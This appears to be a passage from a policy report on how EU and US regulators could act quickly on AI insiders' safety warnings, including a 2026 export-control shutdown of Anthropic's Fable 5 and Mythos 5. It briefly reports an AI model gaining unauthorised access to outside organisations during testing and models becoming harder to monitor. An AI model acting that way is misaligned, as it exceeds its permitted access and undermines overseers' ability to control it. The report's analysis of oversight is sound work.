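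The European Commission adopted its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20. They took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Much of the regulation concerns fines. To impose one, the Commission has to open proceedings, send preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The developer can ask for more time and can see the Commission's evidence. A dispute about confidential documents can add a week or more.

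The minimum reply period alone is half of the 42-day window for Mythos Preview, and longer than the 13 days between GPT-5.6 Sol's preview and its general release. The regulation has no deadline for the decision itself. It does bar fines more than five years after the conduct ended, but each new step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts that clock, up to a total of ten years. (Court proceedings can extend it further.)

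The Commission's power to require a safeguard or a recall is separate from its power to fine, which is the biggest difference from an American consumer-protection case. It can use this power before it opens proceedings for a fine, so it does not have to finish a case like the one against X before it restricts a model. Nobody knows how quickly it would act, because it has never restricted a model under the Act. Any developer facing a recall would probably challenge it in court.

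Evaluations could help officials check an insider's claim. The Commission can demand the same access as the developer's own employees have to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also make the developer turn off logging. If an insider described a prompt that makes a model behave dangerously, officials could then try it without the company seeing what they tested. The regulation lets the Commission set the deadline for granting access in each decision.

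According to Stan, the EU spent months before August seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access.

Staffing may limit investigations more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. METR needed 78 days to assess one cooperative company. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do some of this work, including members of its scientific panel, who can be appointed without a public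 call.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

By July 31, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de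 sécurité*.

The requests about the incidents took longer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On October 9, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent both companies formal demands. That report came 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, about as long as the FTC took to send its first confirmed demands after opening its investigation.

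According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the company had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and California had already sued. If the Commission opens a case in December and takes as long as it did with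 X, it will impose a fine in late 2028.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could go further and restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. Such a threat may affect how a developer plans its next launch in Europe, though neither company appears to have held back a model because of it.

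A dispute about whether the AI Act covers the two incidents could also slow the Commission down. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption applies because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

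Whether the exemption covers internal testing matters a great deal to an insider, who is most useful before launch. If it does, a warning about a dangerous experiment may fall outside the Act until the developer releases the model. The Commission may still know that a model is coming when the insider contacts it, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the criteria for the most advanced category.

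The information requests have also given insiders a simpler kind of violation to report, because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect information. For example, an employee might have records showing that the company's answer about its test environments was false.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

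| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code does not set a deadline for the AI Office to respond.

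These rules cover more incidents that might serve as early warnings than California's do. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline, whereas California said the hack fell below its reporting threshold. The five-day deadline is also a third as long as California's ordinary one. If OpenAI had discovered a serious breach on the first day of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, it would have had to report it to the AI Office by July 1, eight days before general release.

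Much of this system depends on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. Insiders could do some of this checking, since they can see whether an incident report left something out.

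### What the whistleblower channel promises

The whistleblower tool, open since November 2025, is one of three reporting channels at the AI Office. The other two, for complaints about AI systems and for companies that build products on another developer's model, require people to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

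AIWI, which publishes a guide for AI insiders, writes that they can use the tool to report activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, as well as broken rules. The AI Office can assess the concern and give feedback even if nobody has violated the Act. This is an advantage over the SEC and the FTC, although the office would still need a legal basis to restrict a model.

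According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, establishes within 14 whether the matter falls within its remit, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets similar limits for national authorities, which must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

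The Directive defines feedback as information about the action that an authority plans or has taken, and the reasons for it. That could be a letter saying that officials have asked the company for documents, or that they have closed the file. Officials may still be investigating when they send feedback, and the developer can release the model in the meantime. Officials can also act before the deadline, and can send follow-up questions through the tool, even to someone who reported anonymously.

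Suppose an evaluator had reported GPT-6 Astra to the AI Office on August 7, the day OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Under these deadlines, the office would have had to confirm receipt by August 18 and decide later that month whether it was competent to handle the report. OpenAI launched Astra on September 3. Feedback would have been due around November 7, ten days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, or in February 2027 if the office had extended the deadline to six months.

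The Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since August 2, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). People who reported in the tool's first eight months had to rely on the AI Office to keep their identity confidential. The Directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it may do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco. AIWI notes that employees in the United States may qualify for protection from the SEC, but they have to file separately.

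Insiders should also be careful about which documents they send. The AI Office promises to treat reports confidentially, but if the Commission opens proceedings to impose a fine, the developer can ask to see the evidence. Under the procedural regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents agree that the Commission may grant access to them. Unredacted copies go only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not share them with the developer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. The developer still receives redacted versions of every document that the preliminary findings mention. If only three people had access to a test result, removing a name may not hide who sent it.

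## Emergency procedures that can act in days or weeks

Some regulators can restrain a company before they finish investigating it. Italy's data-protection authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after first asking its owners for information. Ireland's regulator went to court over X's Grok model, and within two days X promised to stop training it on Europeans' posts. The European Commission got TikTok to suspend part of a new app in a week. All three regulators relied mainly on facts already public or in their own files. The SEC, the FTC and state attorneys general can ask for emergency orders about as quickly, but they mostly use them to stop fraud and protect money. None appears to have used one to hold back an AI model.

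### The SEC's trading suspensions and court orders

The SEC's quickest power is to suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. The commissioners can do this without a judge if they think "the public interest and the protection of investors so require", a test quoted in Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC halts trading in 3 penny stocks tied to cryptocurrency* (2018). According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency may suspend trading when a company has not published current information or its public information may be inaccurate.

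The SEC still uses this power often. In September 2025 it suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, whose shares had risen nearly 1,000% in less than three weeks after promotion on social media. By February 2026 it had suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia, and the stock exchanges were extending the ten-day suspensions indefinitely with their own halts (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*, 2026).

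An insider's warning could lead the SEC to suspend trading in a listed developer's shares if it cast doubt on what the company had told investors about safety. But the company could still launch its model the same day, because the order covers only the shares. The SEC would probably hesitate to suspend trading in a stock as large as that of Google's parent, Alphabet, over a disputed test result, since the suspension would hurt the investors it was meant to protect.

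The SEC can issue a stop order to suspend a public share offering if its registration documents contain a material falsehood. The agency has to give notice and offer a hearing within 15 days. OpenAI filed for a public offering days before the states' subpoena of June 2026. A stop order would not cover a company's AI model, but a company in that position might delay a model to protect the sale.

The SEC needs an order from a federal judge to restrain anything else. Its lawyers have to show that someone is violating securities law or is about to. They can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge may grant on the day they file. Under the federal court rules, an order granted without notice to the defendant expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a preliminary injunction that lasts until the case ends. The SEC often asks for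 an asset freeze as well, so the money is still there if it wins.

The SEC sued Telegram on October 11, 2019, and got a restraining order the same day. Telegram had raised $1.7 billion from investors and promised to deliver their digital tokens by October 31. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2020, and Telegram abandoned the project in May. However, Telegram had sold the tokens in early 2018 and said it had been seeking the agency's views for 18 months, so SEC staff had plenty of time to prepare before filing.

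### Emergency orders for the FTC and the states

The FTC can ask a federal judge for a restraining order or a preliminary injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act when someone "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the agency enforces (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green). The commissioners must approve the case before staff file it. The judge decides whether an order is in the public interest, "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", according to the statute as quoted by Applied Antitrust (2025). Weighing the equities means comparing the harm the order would prevent with the harm it would cause. If the FTC gets an order before issuing its own administrative complaint, it has at most 20 days to issue one, or the order lapses.

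The FTC came to rely on section 13(b) because its internal procedure was too slow to stop fraudsters from spending or hiding the money. *Striking the proper balance*, a law review article on the section, explains that a federal judge could freeze assets, stop continuing violations and decide the whole case in one place. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not let the FTC recover money for consumers, so the agency now needs another legal basis for many freezes, such as the violation of a specific FTC rule.

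According to Antitrust Magazine (2017), a company may first learn of an FTC case from a restraining order, an asset freeze or a court's appointment of a receiver to run the business. Jeff Ifrah, a defence lawyer interviewed by his own firm, Ifrah Law, considers the process draconian. He describes FTC lawyers bringing a judge a prepared order to sign in the company's absence. The company is then "essentially barred" from doing business until a hearing, which the judge must set within a few days.

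A judge would have little reason to grant an order against OpenAI or Anthropic without notice. Judges do this mainly when the defendant might destroy evidence or move money abroad, and a large developer with thousands of employees is unlikely to disappear. The developer would probably get a few days to respond, and would have good lawyers and its own safety experts.

State attorneys general can seek similar orders from state judges. In California, a judge who grants a temporary order without notice must hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Under a 1983 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, if a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public authority shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. New York's attorney general can apply for an order against persistent fraud or illegality on five days'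 notice. These rules would let a state get an order within a week of filing, although preparing the case would take longer.

### How an American order could reach a model

A false statement is the easiest violation to prove, but it gives an agency only a weak argument for stopping a launch. Suppose a developer plans to advertise that its model passed a safety test it failed. The FTC could argue that the company is about to deceive its customers, and an insider's copy of the test report might be enough to show that the agency would probably win. But the judge could order the company only to remove the claim, and the developer could then release the same model without it.

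To stop the release itself, the agency has to argue that releasing the model is the violation. The FTC could do this under its unfairness power, which does not depend on a broken promise. It used that power in December 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, and the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. But Rite Aid had been using the system for years, so the FTC could point to customers whom employees had wrongly accused, whereas it would have to predict the harm from an unreleased model.

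This argument is strongest for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. The agency could tell the judge that a two-week delay would cost the company some revenue, but that nobody could recall copies once they were downloaded. The developer would probably reply that the order restricts its speech before a court has decided the case, and a judge might take that objection seriously.

California's public nuisance theory may fit better than either of the FTC's theories, because its natural remedy is an order against the dangerous testing itself. But a judge who has never handled such a claim may be reluctant to grant one in an emergency hearing.

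An anonymous tip may be enough for officials to open an inquiry, but a judge deciding any of these emergency requests will usually expect sworn statements and documents that someone can authenticate. An insider might therefore have to be identified, at least to the judge, within weeks of reporting. Even with a cooperative witness and a clear test report, preparing a case this new in two or three weeks would be fast. That could have fitted into the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release, but not into the 13 days of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview.

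### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European data-protection authorities have come closest to stopping an AI service in days. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a national authority can restrict or ban a company's processing of personal data without first going to a judge. A hosted chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a ban on processing their data can amount to a ban on the service.

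Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use this power against a frontier developer. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' information. The Garante read about it in the press and opened an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30 the Garante's president, acting alone under an urgency rule, restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days, and the board ratified this one on April 8.

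OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The company had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, 16 days before the order. Italians therefore lost access to a new frontier model, although the Garante's complaint was not about its capabilities.

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on April 3 and met its board by video two days later. On April 11 the authority offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and ask users their age, among other things. ChatGPT returned on April 28, 29 days after the order. The order quickly led to new safeguards, one of the changes that would count as success for an insider's warning.

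The ordinary investigation took much longer and achieved less. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on November 2, 2024, 583 days after the emergency order. OpenAI challenged the fine, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on the 2024 decision, so the case does not settle whether the 2023 emergency order was lawful.

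The Garante acted even faster on DeepSeek, issuing its order on January 30, 2025, two days after it sent the companies behind the chatbot a request for information. The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, but the Garante found that DeepSeek was still serving registered Italian users through its website. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) draws most of its other evidence from the company's public privacy policy, which was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and disclosed that DeepSeek stored the data in China.

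The order took effect as soon as the companies received it, and the authority opened its full investigation the same day. But the order covered the service DeepSeek ran, and DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on January 20. Anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep using the model on their own computer.

Other national authorities may find it harder to issue an order like the one against ChatGPT. In early 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each authority could act against it directly. Its Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data in February 2024, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority for most cross-border cases. Another country's authority can still act alone under Article 66 of the GDPR if there is "an urgent need to act" to protect people's rights. Its measure applies only in that country and lasts at most three months.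 The authority can also ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, for an urgent decision within two weeks.

The bigger limitation is that the privacy law covers only personal data, and a warning that a model can break into computer networks does not in itself concern personal data. An authority could still use the law if the model leaked users' information or the developer trained it unlawfully on their messages. But if officials used a privacy complaint as a pretext to stop a model they feared for other reasons, the developer would have a good argument on appeal.

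### Ireland's application over Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission used a different procedure against X in August 2024. Section 134 of the Data Protection Act lets the Commission ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when the Commission sees an "urgent need to act" to protect people's rights. The Commission must convince a judge, but the judge can set a hearing within days.

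X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts since May 7. The setting that allowed this was on by default (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024), so any user could check it. The regulator had spent months in discussions with the company. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2024), the regulator asked X to stop using the data or delay the next version of Grok, expected that month, and X refused both.

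The regulator went to court on August 6. Brussels Signal's *X slams ‘draconian’ Irish demand to cease Grok AI data processing* (2024) reports X's objection that the order would be "draconian". On August 8, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes this as the first use of section 134. X made the promise permanent on September 4, 29 days after the application, and the court closed the case.

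According to remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), the judge, Leonie Reynolds, accepted that the matter was urgent partly because X introduced its safeguards months after it began using the data. That part of the case needed no technical evaluation of Grok.

This is a rare case in which a regulator asked a developer to delay a model and then went to court within weeks, but the regulator did not get the delay. X's promise concerned training data, and its sister company xAI released Grok-2 five days later, on August 13. The regulator might have obtained a broader order if X had kept fighting, but the promise removed the urgency.

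### Interim measures at the European Commission

Once it has opened formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures under the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 70 requires urgency "due to the risk of serious damage for the recipients of the service" and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. A prima facie finding means that, on the evidence so far, a company appears to have broken the law. The Commission does not need a judge's approval. It sets an end date for the measure and can renew it.

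The Commission came close to using this power against TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos and could exchange them for vouchers. On April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its assessment of the app's risks (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok missed the deadline, then missed an extended one. On April 22 the Commission opened proceedings, warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme, and gave TikTok until April 24 to respond.

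TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme that day, for an initial 60 days, so the Commission never adopted its order. On August 5, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made legally binding TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of certain new features and submit a report before launching them. The Commission's key evidence was that it had not received this report, so it did not have to prove that the app was addictive. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice creates a similar opportunity, because developers that sign it promise to give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models by the time they launch it. If an insider reported that a developer was about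 to launch without one, officials could check the claim in an afternoon.

The Commission has moved more slowly over Grok. In early 2026 it ordered X to preserve documents about the chatbot, after users had made it produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On January 26 it opened an investigation and warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" (quoted in IT-Online). It appears to have imposed none in the 313 days to December 5. X tightened some of Grok's image tools, which may have weakened the case for urgency. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) questions what regulators can achieve in more contested cases if they cannot enforce the law in a case about child sexual abuse images.

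Antitrust law has the most demanding test and the slowest procedure. To issue an emergency order, the Commission must show an apparent infringement and a risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition". It has issued two such orders under the current rules, which date from 2003. The first, against the chipmaker Broadcom, came in October 2019, about a year after the investigation began. The second, on June 9, 2026, required Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days.

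The Meta order came 160 to 190 days after the investigation opened in December 2025, depending on the exact day. Officials could read the restrictive terms, which Meta had published, and rivals complained. But after the Commission sent formal objections in February, Meta let rivals back in for a fee in March. Officials then had to send new objections in April and hold a hearing in May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). An AI developer could similarly gain time by changing a model or its safeguards each time a regulator was close to a decision.

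Meta appealed the Commission's interim order in August. In 2001, a court suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health. According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, that suspension probably explains why the Commission left the power unused for nearly two decades. The power would be little help to an insider with a safety warning because it protects competition, and the Meta order made AI assistants easier to reach. The Digital Markets Act has a similar emergency power, but only against gatekeepers that appear to have broken its rules.

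The AI Act is the only one of these EU laws written for models. It appears to have no separate article on interim measures for them, but the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model can serve the same purpose. Article 93 lets the Commission do this "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can require the developer to add safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The wording for the harsher measure is looser, though a court would almost certainly expect the Commission to justify choosing it.

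The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. The Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait, so it could legally impose a restriction within days. But it would need evidence that could survive an appeal, which would probably take several weeks of testing unless the developer's own documents prove the danger. The Act also lets the AI Office's scientific panel send an alert when it suspects a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and a panel member's alert might be more persuasive than a tip from an unknown employee. Nobody has tested whether the Commission can use Article 93 before a model reaches the European market.

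### Public evidence and the insider's part

In the fast cases, the regulators needed little time to verify what had happened. Newspapers had reported the ChatGPT bug, DeepSeek had published its privacy policy, X users could see the Grok setting, and the Commission knew that TikTok had not sent its report. The companies could dispute what the law required but could hardly deny these facts.

An insider's evidence is usually useful because nobody outside the company has it. It suits an emergency procedure best when officials can compare it with something they already have, such as a published safety promise or their own record of which reports the developer has filed. It is much harder for them to act in an emergency on a claim that a model poses a danger only a long evaluation could confirm.

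The companies in the fast cases had all already started the conduct that worried the regulator. ChatGPT had been available for four months and TikTok Lite for a couple of weeks. None of these regulators prevented a first launch, although TikTok paused its plans to release the rewards programme in other EU countries. The Telegram order did prevent a first launch, because Telegram had announced a delivery date and the delivery was the alleged offence.

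The table ranks the routes by the time from an authority's first formal step, such as a court filing or a request for information, to the first legally binding effect. It leaves out preparation, which probably takes longer than the procedure in most American cases. Where no suitable case exists, the times are estimated rather than documented.

| Route | Who must approve | Time to first binding effect | How long it lasts | Could it stop a model's release? |
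|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trading suspension | SEC commissioners | Same day | Up to 10 business days | No, only trading in shares |
| SEC emergency court order | Commissioners, then a federal judge | Same day (Telegram) | 14 days if granted without notice, longer with an injunction | Only if the release is part of a securities violation |
| FTC order under section 13(b) | Commissioners, then a federal judge | Estimate: 1 to 7 days | Same as for the SEC's court orders | Possibly, on an unfairness theory; untested |
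| Data-protection order, Italy | The Garante, or its president in urgent cases | 2 days (DeepSeek) | Until the Garante lifts it | Yes, for a hosted service in Italy, on privacy grounds |
| Data-protection application, Ireland | High Court judge | 2 days (Grok) | As the court decides; X's promise became permanent | Possibly; X's promise covered only training data |
| State temporary order | State judge | Estimate: 1 to 7 days | In California, 15 to 22 days until a hearing, then longer with an injunction | Possibly, on a nuisance theory; untested |
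| AI Act restriction or recall | European Commission | Estimate: 2 to 8 weeks | As the Commission decides | Yes, in the EU, but untested before launch |
| DSA interim measures | European Commission | 110 days to binding commitments (TikTok Lite), after a voluntary suspension on day 7 | A fixed period, renewable | Only for a model built into a very large platform or search engine |
| Antitrust interim measures | European Commission | 160 to 190 days (Meta) | Up to three years in Meta's case | No, they protect competition |

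## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 11, 2026, Amazon's chief executive told a US cabinet secretary that his researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 p.m. the next day, a letter from the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The models stayed offline for 19 days. An ordinary employee with the same evidence would have lacked most of the advantages that made this warning work so quickly.

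### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Most of the times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported the 1 p.m. call and its deadline in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, citing a source at Anthropic. The shutdown time comes from Willison (2026), a programmer whose script messaged Fable 5 about once a minute until it stopped answering.

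| Eastern Time | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Tue, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – |
| Thu, June 11, evening | Amazon reports the flaw to officials | 2 days |
| Fri, June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | 13 to 19 hours |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 2 hours 51 minutes |
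| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering Willison | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Fri, June 26 | Officials allow approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| Tue, June 30 | The government lifts the controls | 4 days |
| Wed, July 1 | Anthropic restores service | 1 day |

If Amazon made its report between 6 p.m. and midnight on Thursday, the response therefore took 22 to 28 hours. Axios puts the report on Thursday night, but other accounts give only the day. If Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first spoke to officials at 9 a.m. that day, the response took 37 hours. Even that is far less than the seven working days that the European Commission's AI Office allows itself to confirm that it has received a tip.

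Jassy's report to the White House was apparently unplanned. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

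The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The NSA concluded that the safeguards could be removed. If it finished before the 1 p.m. call, it had at most 19 hours to do the check, and perhaps much less.

Administration officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. After the 90-minute deadline passed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amodei called back that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

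### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic as saying that officials had not mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials described the order as a "last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Both accounts could be largely true if the morning's calls dealt with a technical flaw and officials first called it a national security threat at 1 p.m.

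Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could have kept the models online by fixing the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model and that he refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The article also reports that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Another source close to the company said only that officials had known about the launch and had not objected.

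The reasons for the order may go beyond Amazon's report. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the flaw. The administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan recount that The Washington Post found the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

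The 22 to 28 hours therefore exclude the weeks officials had already spent worrying about Anthropic and considering this remedy. The government would probably have taken longer to send the same letter after a warning about a company it wasn't already watching.

### How the Commerce Department's letter worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American products and technologies companies need a licence to export. It usually does this by publishing rules and lists, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export from then on. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June 2026 order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model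 (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The second requirement relies on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The restriction did not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

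Anthropic still had to switch the models off for Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities and the order took effect at once. Checking the people who signed up directly would not have been enough. If a company in Ohio had built Fable 5 into a tool for its staff, Anthropic would have seen requests from an American customer, but not whether the employee typing them was a Canadian on a work visa. A violation could have brought criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it may have kept out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

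The Commerce Department did not need an investigation because it was not accusing Anthropic of breaking the law. Unlike the SEC or the FTC, it only had to decide that future exports needed its permission. It did not need a judge's approval, which American agencies need for most emergency orders, or have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments either. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but only after the order had taken effect.

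The order might not have survived a legal challenge. In its letter, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted users from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights or source code, and the department's export-control bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could collect enough replies to train a copy of the model, but the bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

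Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

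The legal argument for export controls may be stronger for a model that has not yet been released. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for these controls, and foreign employees at a developer may handle them directly. In principle, the Commerce Department could respond to an early warning with a letter requiring a licence before launch. The letter would be much less useful once the developer had published the weights, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

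### What made the response fast

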